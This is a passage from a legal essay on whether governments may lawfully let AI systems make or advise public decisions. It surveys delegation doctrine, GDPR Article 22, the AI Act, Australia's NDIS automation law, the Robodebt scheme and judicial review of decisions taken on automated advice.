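The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used the platform itself for wrongdoing. The investigation still weakens the claim that a program without personal interests is incorruptible, because the people who write its specifications and update it can take bribes. The Swiss journalist Nicole Anliker notes that AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister.

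### Officials who act in a minister's name

No minister can personally take every decision that the law assigns to the office. English law dealt with this in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the Second World War the government requisitioned a food company's factory, and a senior civil servant signed the notice. The company argued that the notice was invalid because the people named in the regulations had never considered the matter themselves.

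The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene explained that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so the law treats an official's decision as the minister's own, not as a delegated one. On this view, the minister answers to parliament for the result, and would also have to answer for leaving an important decision to someone too junior.

Some serious decisions are exceptions. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered a 1973 order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. A junior minister had made the order, but the court read the legislation as requiring the secretary of state to consider it personally. The detention was therefore unlawful, and the court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape from it.

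It is doubtful whether *Carltona* could cover software. A minister can answer to parliament for a program as well as for a civil servant, which is a reason to extend the rule. But Lord Greene had in mind experienced officials working under the minister's direction, and a program holds no post in the department.

The British parliament expressly authorised computers to decide benefit claims instead of relying on *Carltona*. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain decisions for the secretary of state, provided that an officer is responsible for operating it. This suggests that the drafters thought *Carltona* might not be enough, although parliament sometimes passes a provision just to remove doubt.

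### Surrendering a decision to an adviser

A minister who keeps a power can still act unlawfully by letting someone else exercise it in practice. In *H. Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused permission, saying his policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister did not object. The High Court quashed the refusal. The housing minister was free to consult the agriculture minister and give his views great weight, but had in effect let him make the decision.

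A health secretary who announced she would adopt whichever epidemic measure the system ranked first would be in much the same position. If she instead read the ranking, thought about the residents of the restricted districts and still chose measure B, she would have used her own discretion, though B might be unlawful for other reasons.

A minister may still generally follow a system's advice. In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Board of Trade* (1970), a government department gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the department could apply such a rule as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, a minister could normally accept a system's forecasts if she would seriously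 consider an argument that one of them was wrong.

It is hard to prove that a minister has surrendered a decision. In *Lavender*, the evidence was in the minister's own decision letter. A minister who silently accepts every recommendation leaves no such evidence, and a high rate of agreement proves little by itself, because a minister with a good adviser should agree often.

### Whether a decision needs a mental process

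In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian appeal court had to determine whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office wrote that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, and that this figure included the interest. After he paid, the tax office told him he still owed interest. An officer had typed some details into a template and not checked the resulting letter before it went out.

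Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had concluded that Pintarich should be let off the interest, so there was no decision for him to rely on.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change with technology, because Australian agencies were already deciding large numbers of cases automatically. He would have judged the circumstances from the outside, where the taxpayer had received a clear offer in an official letter and accepted it. Kerr was also concerned about the uncertainty that would follow if an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what its staff had been thinking.

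Applied to government policy, the majority's test would prevent a cabinet from treating a system's unread output as a cabinet decision. But it could also help a government escape a promise generated by its own software. The test is an obstacle to full automation, but it doesn't secure meaningful human control, because a minister who reads a one-page recommendation and agrees with it after a minute has gone through a mental process.

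Parliaments can pass statutes that let computers make official decisions. Australia's Migration Act, for example, lets the minister arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions, which count as the minister's own. Other statutes require a human to take part in some automated decisions about individuals.

### Limits on delegation in the United States

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that Congress may let the executive make rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. This test is lenient, and no federal statute has failed it in the Supreme Court since 1935.

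The Court is more suspicious of private decision-makers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Private bodies may still give advice. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a private company that estimates the cost of subsidies for phone and internet services. The Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set the amount that telecommunications companies must pay. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company only advises the commission, which makes the decision. An agency that uses a supplier's AI system could make the same argument if its officials can change the system's figures in practice.

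In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency may normally delegate decisions to its own staff but needs clear permission from Congress to delegate them to anyone outside the agency. Software that runs on an agency's computers fits neither category.

A president cannot delegate every decision. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a president may direct a subordinate to put his signature on a bill, for example with an autopen (a machine that copies signatures), but must personally decide to approve the bill. By the same reasoning, a president could let an AI system draft a veto message but could not let it decide whether to veto.

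The constitution also controls who may become an "officer of the United States", including people in continuing posts who exercise significant federal authority. The president, a court or the head of a department must appoint these officers, with the Senate's consent for the most senior posts. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges were officers. The commission's staff had chosen them, so the investment adviser who brought the case was entitled to a new hearing before a different judge.

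Properly appointing an AI system would not obviously solve the problem. Federal officers must swear to support the Constitution, and it's hard to see how a program could meaningfully take an oath. The Supreme Court has not had to decide the question. A government lawyer would probably say that the system is a tool and the official who uses it is the officer.

*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) gives some idea of how much that official would have to do. Patent judges were making final decisions that no senior officer could review. The Court let the director of the patent office review those decisions, without requiring the director to look at every case. If judges took the same approach to AI, an official's power to overrule the system might be enough, even if the official rarely used it. However, the judges under review in *Arthrex* were human and were themselves officers.

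US law requires an office-holder to consider the evidence before deciding. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), which concerned maximum charges at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Staff could sift the evidence, but the secretary of agriculture had to consider it before setting the charges. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court added that lawyers should not have questioned the secretary about how he had reached his decision. The duty to consider the evidence is therefore hard to enforce.

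### Coglianese and Lehr's argument

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that US law leaves agencies wide room to use machine learning, even where it replaces human judgement. Their argument about delegation runs roughly like this:

1. Congress may delegate a power if it supplies an intelligible principle.
2. A machine-learning system can't run until people give it a precise goal in the form of an objective function, so its instructions are at least as clear as the law requires.
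3. The limits on private delegation exist because private parties may use public power for their own benefit, and an algorithm has no interests of its own.
4. So an agency may let an algorithm decide if officials set its goals and keep control of how it is used.

They compared algorithms with the measuring instruments agencies already rely on. Nobody thinks an inspector who acts on a pollution meter's reading has delegated power to the meter.

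An older case, *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), gives them some support. The Supreme Court allowed the federal government to use tables in deciding disability benefit claims. Once an official had determined a claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience, the tables showed whether suitable jobs existed. But officials had written those tables, the public had been able to comment on them, and any claimant could look up the relevant row. None of this is true of a trained model unless the agency arranges it.

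The second premise is hard to reconcile with *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot rescue an excessively vague statute by adopting a narrower reading of its own. The intelligible principle must come from Congress, so a precise formula written by the agency can't supply it. Coglianese and Lehr can reply that most statutes pass the test anyway, and that using an algorithm under such a statute creates no new delegation problem. That is probably right, but then the formula's precision matters much less to their case.

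The third premise is true of an algorithm but not of its supplier. A company that trains a system for a ministry may want to sell the ministry more software, or to avoid a regulation that the system will assess. The meter analogy is also imperfect, because officials can check a meter against a known quantity of pollution but can't check the value that a system places on an avoided hospital admission.

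In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron object more broadly that agencies undermine the reason for their power if they hand their judgement to software their staff don't understand. Congress gives agencies power, and courts tolerate it, largely because agencies have expert staff who can respond flexibly to complicated problems. This is more an argument about legitimacy than a rule a court would apply today, and an agency could answer it by employing people who do understand the software.

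When Coglianese and Lehr wrote, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so if a statute gives a decision to "the Secretary", judges will now decide for themselves whether the secretary may leave it to a computer program.

Language models fit the argument least well, because Coglianese and Lehr had in mind systems whose builders state the goal mathematically. A language model's training goals are not those of a public health statute, and an official who types "recommend the best epidemic policy" has not supplied any other goals. Coglianese and Lehr's main condition, that humans set the goals, is then not met.

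## Statutes that require a human in automated decisions

Limits on delegation determine which body may hold a power. Other laws protect people affected by a decision, usually by entitling them to have a human consider their case. Most of these laws apply only if no human took a meaningful part in the original decision, so their scope depends on what counts as meaningful.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

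The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on information about identifiable people, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cutting someone's benefit has a legal effect. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

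An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Governments will normally rely on a law, and Article 22 then requires only "suitable measures" to protect her. The preamble suggests that these should include human intervention, but the article leaves the details to the legislature.

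An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign each output. Europe's data protection authorities rejected this in their 2018 guidelines, which require the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score automatically is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score.

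The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with a poor score. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

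After this judgment, a decision signed by a human can still fall under Article 22. The court did not say how much reliance on an automated result brings a decision under the article, and its case concerned contracts. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the reasoning to the national employment service, a public body that had developed a program to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work.

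The Dutch benefits model would be a harder case, because staff made their decisions without ever seeing the scores. But the scores determined whom staff checked, and a court might well treat the resulting delay in payment as a significant effect in itself.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The article would list the conditions for full automation instead of stating a right, and a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the change. By the summer of 2026 the governments were deadlocked over the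 package and had left it to the incoming Irish presidency, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The existing wording applies until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a new version.

### The British replacement for Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which generally barred fully automated significant decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now fully automate most such decisions if it provides safeguards, although stricter conditions still apply to those that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

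*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Samiul Huq, 2026) sets out the safeguards, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. (Samiul Huq is not the Aziz Huq who argued against a general right to a human decision.) The person affected has the right to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The safeguards apply only to decisions based at least partly on personal data and made without meaningful human involvement. Huq points out that they do not apply if an official is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

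Article 22A does not define meaningful human involvement. It only requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations specifying that certain kinds of cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. Both houses of parliament must approve the regulations, but a government that wanted to automate more of its own work could still propose a lower standard for itself. The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

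The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both houses, describes the wider law on AI as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It asks for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

### The German and French rules

Under Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act, its formal decision in a particular case, entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits this. The authority must also have no discretion about what to do and no margin of judgement in applying the law. An examiner grading an oral exam has such a margin, while an official calculating a fee from a fixed table does not.

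Section 35a is close to the test that Mitrou and colleagues proposed for full automation, but it does not govern tax or social security. These have their own, more lenient rules, which allow full automation unless something about the case gives an official a reason to handle it personally. Section 35a also does not restrict automated advice, so an official who has discretion may use a system's recommendation as long as she makes the decision.

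France's parliament, by contrast, decided in 2018 to let authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone under certain conditions. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, if asked, explain the main features of how it works. It may not use sensitive data in these decisions or decide an appeal by algorithm alone.

Senators challenged the law, arguing that the government would be surrendering its power to make rules to algorithms that define their own. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, upheld these provisions in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned roughly as follows:

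1. The law lets an algorithm assess a person's situation only by rules and criteria that the authority has set in advance.
2. The authority must control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail how it handled her case.
3. So an algorithm that can revise its own rules, without the authority's control and approval, may not be the sole basis for an individual decision.

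The ban on self-revising algorithms does not cover a model that is trained once and then left unchanged. An authority could also retrain a model every month if it checked and approved each version. The duty to explain is probably the greater obstacle, because an agency might approve every update to a large language model and still be unable to explain in detail how the model reached a particular result. An agency can avoid both problems by having an official take a genuine part in the decision, since the ruling concerns algorithms that decide alone.

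### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of any system that the Act classes as high-risk. The rule applies whether the system makes the final decision itself or only advises the person who does.

Most of the duty falls on the company that builds the system, which must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. The design must also allow them to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26 of the Act, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

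Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A system that does not materially influence a decision, for example because it only does preparatory work, can be exempt from the high-risk rules, but not if it profiles people.

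Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). This amendment is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22.

### Australia's disability insurance law

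Australia has moved towards more automation. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with disabilities and had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). A bill of May 2026 proposed to let computer programs make some of the scheme's discretionary decisions. Parliament passed it on 19 August, and the governor-general signed it the next day, as the NDIS announced. It is now Act No. 66 of 2026. Under the original bill's timetable, the automation provisions would have started on 27 August.

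The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (July 2026) explains the provisions, which allow the scheme's chief executive to arrange for a program to make "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is in order. The law then treats the program's action as the chief executive's own for all purposes. The agency would therefore find it hard to argue, as the Australian tax office did in *Pintarich*, that it had made no decision.

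Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must publish an instrument that works like a decision tree. It lists circumstances in which the answer is always yes and others in which it is always no, all of which a program must be able to establish objectively. A human decides any case that fits neither list. The memorandum gives the example of a claim for a piece of equipment that costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

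The government's main argument for automation is that the agency handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day, which the agency says it could not process by hand. The government also argues that its approach is cautious, because a program can only make judgements that a human would always make in the same way. The Act lists only a few provisions for automation, mostly about claims and payments. The minister can add others by an order that parliament may reject, and the government is considering adding the age and residency requirements for joining the scheme.

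Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, were among the critics. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, they wrote that they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised automated discretion. They illustrated the problem with two imaginary benefits. The first goes to everyone on a register of citizens, so a program can check the register. The second goes only to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, so someone has to judge each person's circumstances, and a fixed set of categories will miss unusual cases.

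Brennan and colleagues also objected that only the chief executive, not staff, can replace a program's wrong decision with a correct one. The chief executive has no duty to consider requests to do so. An error rate of only 0.1% would produce 660 wrong decisions among the 660,000 claims handled each day. Participants can still seek a review of any decision that would be reviewable if a human had made it, but Brennan and colleagues doubted that most would have the knowledge or resources to do this.

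Some proposals would have allowed automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person. People with Disability Australia, a representative organisation, wanted parliament to go further. Its *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) proposed an amendment prohibiting automated decisions.

The government made some concessions. The chief executive must now publish each proposed instrument at least seven days before it takes effect, and an independent reviewer will examine the law in 2029 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). The department's later summary of the Senate's amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no further change to automation.

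The law is less radical than the phrase "evaluative determination" suggests, because a decision tree replaces discretion with rules instead of using a program to assess each case on its merits. A decision tree is also less flexible than the grant rule in *British Oxygen*, where officials had to listen to anyone with something new to say, because a program that must always refuse in certain circumstances cannot take new arguments into account.

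The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that programs operate lawfully, and notices must state that a program made the decision. These safeguards are weaker than they look because breaching either duty does not in itself make the decision invalid. The government defends this by arguing that doubts about validity could disrupt thousands of payments a day. Courts can still overturn a decision for other legal errors.

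Programs that only recommend a result to an official do not need authorisation under the new provisions. The agency also plans to use an assessment tool called I-CAN. According to press reports that Brennan and colleagues cite, staff will interview participants but will not be able to change the plan the tool generates, only to request a new assessment with different inputs. The agency said this was not an automated system because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues replied that a human makes a process less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome.

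Barrett explains in *AI in the NDIS* that, from 10 December 2026, organisations subject to Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if they use personal information in programs that make significant decisions about people or substantially assist in making them. This requirement does not give people a right to a human decision.

### General policies fall outside most of these rules

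Suppose a health minister adopts measure B, the restrictions in certain districts, because a system ranked it first. If the forecasts used only totals, such as hospital admissions per district, the GDPR would not apply to them, because such totals normally identify nobody. Even if the system used individual hospital records, it would have done so to predict the epidemic, not to decide anything about those patients.

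A resident could argue that the restrictions have legal effects for her, and that the minister relied so heavily on the ranking that it was the real decision. After SCHUFA, her argument about reliance is fairly strong. But the title of Article 22 refers to "automated individual decision-making", and a court would probably see restrictions on whole districts as a general measure. She would face the same difficulty under the British rules.

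German law covers some general measures, because an authority can address an administrative act to a whole group of people. Bavaria imposed its first Covid-19 lockdown in March 2020 with such an order. Under a rule like section 35a, a program could not have issued it alone, because the authorities had discretion over which restrictions to impose. But governments can also adopt such measures as regulations, which are not administrative acts, and in either case a minister can still take automated advice.

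The French ruling suggests a limit on automated rule-making. The Constitutional Council told the senators that algorithms would only apply rules the authority had already set. An algorithm that wrote the rules might therefore be unconstitutional, but the Council did not have to decide this. A minister who accepts or rejects an algorithm's recommendation, however, still makes the rule herself.

The AI Act also covers advice, but whether it applies to the minister's system depends mainly on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which spans eight areas.

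| Area | Examples of listed uses | Mainly about particular people? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, recognising emotions | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or the supply of water and electricity | No |
| Education | Deciding on admissions, marking exams | Yes |
| Employment | Choosing between job applicants, monitoring workers | Yes |
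| Essential services | Assessing eligibility for public benefits, scoring credit | Yes |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence or a suspect's risk of reoffending | Yes |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum applications | Yes |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges apply the law, influencing how people vote | Partly |

The Act protects people from more than decisions about them individually. A system that monitors water pressure can be high-risk even though it decides nothing about anyone, and the last area on the list covers systems intended to influence an election. But none of the eight areas includes advising a minister on which policy to adopt, so the system that recommended measure B would almost certainly not be high-risk.

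The Act would cover some policies once officials applied them to individuals. An AI system that set each patient's hours of home care, as the Arkansas algorithm did, would probably be high-risk because it determined how much of a public service a person received, but a system that advised the state on which formula to adopt would not be. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only within the existing areas, so including advice to ministers would probably require new legislation. The Act's rules for general-purpose language models apply to developers and do not require a minister to examine a model's advice.

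Under the Australian law, a general policy can bypass the protections for individual decisions, because the minister can reduce funding for certain kinds of support in many people's plans at once. In an example from the government's memorandum, a participant called Jorge has a two-year plan that includes $20,000 for social and community activities. When his plan renews for one year, the starting amount is $10,000, which a hypothetical 25% cut by the minister reduces to $7,500.

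Because the law treats the renewal as automatic, not as a decision, Jorge has no right to a review of the renewal itself, and the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply. If the minister had chosen 25% because an AI system recommended it, those safeguards would not require her to disclose this or to consider another figure. Parliament examines the minister's order before it takes effect, so its members would have to ask where the number came from.

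## How courts test a decision taken on automated advice

Laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act mostly leave a minister free to adopt a policy because an AI system recommended it. People affected by the policy can still ask for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it chose the best policy. A court that finds the decision unlawful usually quashes it, but the minister may then make the same decision again if she does so lawfully.

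A court may ask whether the official who took the decision had the power to act, used that power for its intended purpose, considered the relevant matters and knew enough to decide. It may also ask whether the decision respected equality, imposed a proportionate burden, came with reasons and followed the required procedure. Countries divide up these questions differently, and not every question applies to every decision. English judges, for example, usually test proportionality only when a case involves human rights.

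### Power, purpose and relevant matters

A system can recommend something the minister has no legal power to do. A program that ranks epidemic measures by hospital admissions and cost contains no information about the statute unless someone supplies it, and a language model may cite a section that parliament has repealed. The minister doesn't gain the power to act by honestly believing that the advice was sound.

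A minister must also use a power for the purpose parliament intended. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), a minister refused to refer milk producers' complaint about prices to an investigating committee, partly because people would expect him to act on its report. The House of Lords held that he could not use his discretion to frustrate the aims of the statute. An automated system's objective function may include the wrong purpose. Suppose a statute allows school closures only to control infection, but the system's formula also rewards savings on teachers' pay. A minister who simply follows the system's ranking may then be closing schools partly to save money.

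A court can also quash a decision if the minister ignored something the statute required her to consider, or relied on something it excluded. A written formula makes this easier to prove, because it lists what the system counted. If the formula leaves something out, the minister can still consider it herself, but only if she knows it is missing. Similarly, if a program that summarises asylum interviews omits a threat the applicant described, the official may never consider it. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) assesses such tools under public law, data protection law and equality law.

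### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example of a government automating something it had no legal power to do. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning.

The Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. A computer compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income recipients had reported to the welfare agency. Recipients had to explain any difference. If they did not reply or could not find their old payslips, the computer spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the average.

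Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. The computer averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, which is A$800 above the limit and would reduce her benefit by A$400. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

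Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme's data for the later royal commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that income averaging assumed stable earnings all year. Many people without standard full-time jobs were unlikely to have stable earnings, especially students, because Australia's academic and tax years do not coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he had warned about the flaw in 2017 but could hardly believe that the government was using the method.

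The scheme was unlawful because the statute based these benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight. An annual average does not show fortnightly earnings, so it could not prove that a debt existed. The burden of proof was on the government, but in practice recipients had to prove from old payslips that they owed nothing.

Officials had several warnings. In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. The minister, Scott Morrison, was told in an early briefing that the plan would need a change in the law, but the 2015 cabinet proposal said it would not. The royal commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he never asked what had changed. He rejected this finding.

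From 2017, the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions also ruled against averaging in individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous such rulings. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. In 2018 a law firm advised the department that the scheme was unlawful, but officials left the advice in draft.

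The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient. By then the scheme had collected about A$750 million of the A$1.7 billion it claimed. The government settled a class action in 2020 and, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

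*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the commission, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. According to the broadcaster SBS, Holmes recommended raising welfare payments instead of setting up a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complicated.

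Clerks doing the same division by hand would have acted just as unlawfully, but they could not have raised so many debts. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, often asking employers for the actual figures, while the automated scheme could start that many reviews in a week.

### Whether the minister knew enough

In English law, a minister who fails to ask an obvious question may be acting unlawfully. The leading case is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. The education secretary thought the council could not select the next year's pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He called its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the plan.

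Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary had to determine whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, but he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers. The House of Lords ruled for the council.

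In December 2026 Huq argued that this duty to inquire extends to AI. In his view, officials should check not only the facts of the case but also whether any system that materially influences the decision is suitable and reliable. How much they must check depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. A health secretary using the epidemic ranking might need to know how accurate the predictor's earlier forecasts were and how much of its data came from the restricted districts.

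*Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, is an obstacle to Huq's argument. The High Court held that deciding what inquiries to make is mainly up to the public body. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. This is the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case about a cinema licence. A claimant must show that the missing information was so important that deciding without it was irrational, not just that another inquiry would have been sensible.

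Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests instead that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can already become more demanding, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, the system's reliability may be central to whether the decision is rational. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information.

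Huq's reply is convincing when a minister asked nothing about the system. The outcome is less clear if she asked the supplier, received a one-page assurance and made no further inquiries. A court applying *Plantagenet Alliance* might well accept this as sufficient, whereas a court applying Craig's closer review could require an independent test. *Balajigari* should help people who challenge cabinet decisions, since cabinets have wide discretion, but judges also tend to defer to ministers on broad policy.

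Even under the existing standard, poor records could make a decision hard to defend. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns of this risk when an authority cannot explain the source, relevance or quality of the system's main inputs. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers *Tameside* as a possible way to challenge decisions made without data that a public body could have collected.

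Sometimes automated advice contains a factual error. West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot while compiling intelligence to support a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at a football match in November 2025. Copilot's output included an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar*. The chief constable announced his retirement after an official report exposed this and other failings.

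English courts can quash a decision based on a mistake about an existing fact. In *E v Home Secretary* (2004), the Court of Appeal required that the fact be uncontentious and verifiable, that the person challenging the decision not be responsible for the mistake, and that the mistake play a material part in the reasoning. A court can easily verify whether a match took place, but it might still find that one false detail in a large dossier made no difference. A forecast of hospital admissions that later proves wrong would normally not count, because it was not a mistake about an existing fact.

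### Equality

Public bodies in Britain must have "due regard" to the need to prevent discrimination and promote equality. This duty concerns how they make a decision and does not guarantee a particular result. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to software. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had challenged the police's use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, research suggested that such technology could be less accurate for ethnic minorities.

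The police had never properly checked whether their software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges understood those reasons but held that they did not release the police from their duty. The police pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court considered this an important safeguard, but not a substitute for testing the software, partly because people also make mistakes when identifying faces.

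The court did not find that the software was biased. A minister could therefore lose a case over a fair system because she had not checked it for bias. If a check finds differences between groups, the system is not automatically unlawful, but the authority has to consider whether it can justify them. According to Counsel's *Good decision making*, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions found such differences by age, illness, nationality and couple status in its Advances Model, which looks for possible fraud in requests for early benefit payments.

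The equality duty also applies to the information ministers receive before they choose a policy. In *Bracking* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed the decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people live in their own homes. Officials had not made clear to the minister how many people thought the closure would put their independence at risk. The government then considered the effects more fully, decided again to close the fund, and won the legal challenge that followed. The case did not involve AI, but an automated summary of consultation replies could leave a minister just as badly informed.

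### Proportionate burdens

In human rights cases, English courts first ask whether the policy's aim is important enough to justify limiting a right. They then apply the usual proportionality test, which includes asking whether the policy strikes a fair balance between the people it burdens and everyone else.

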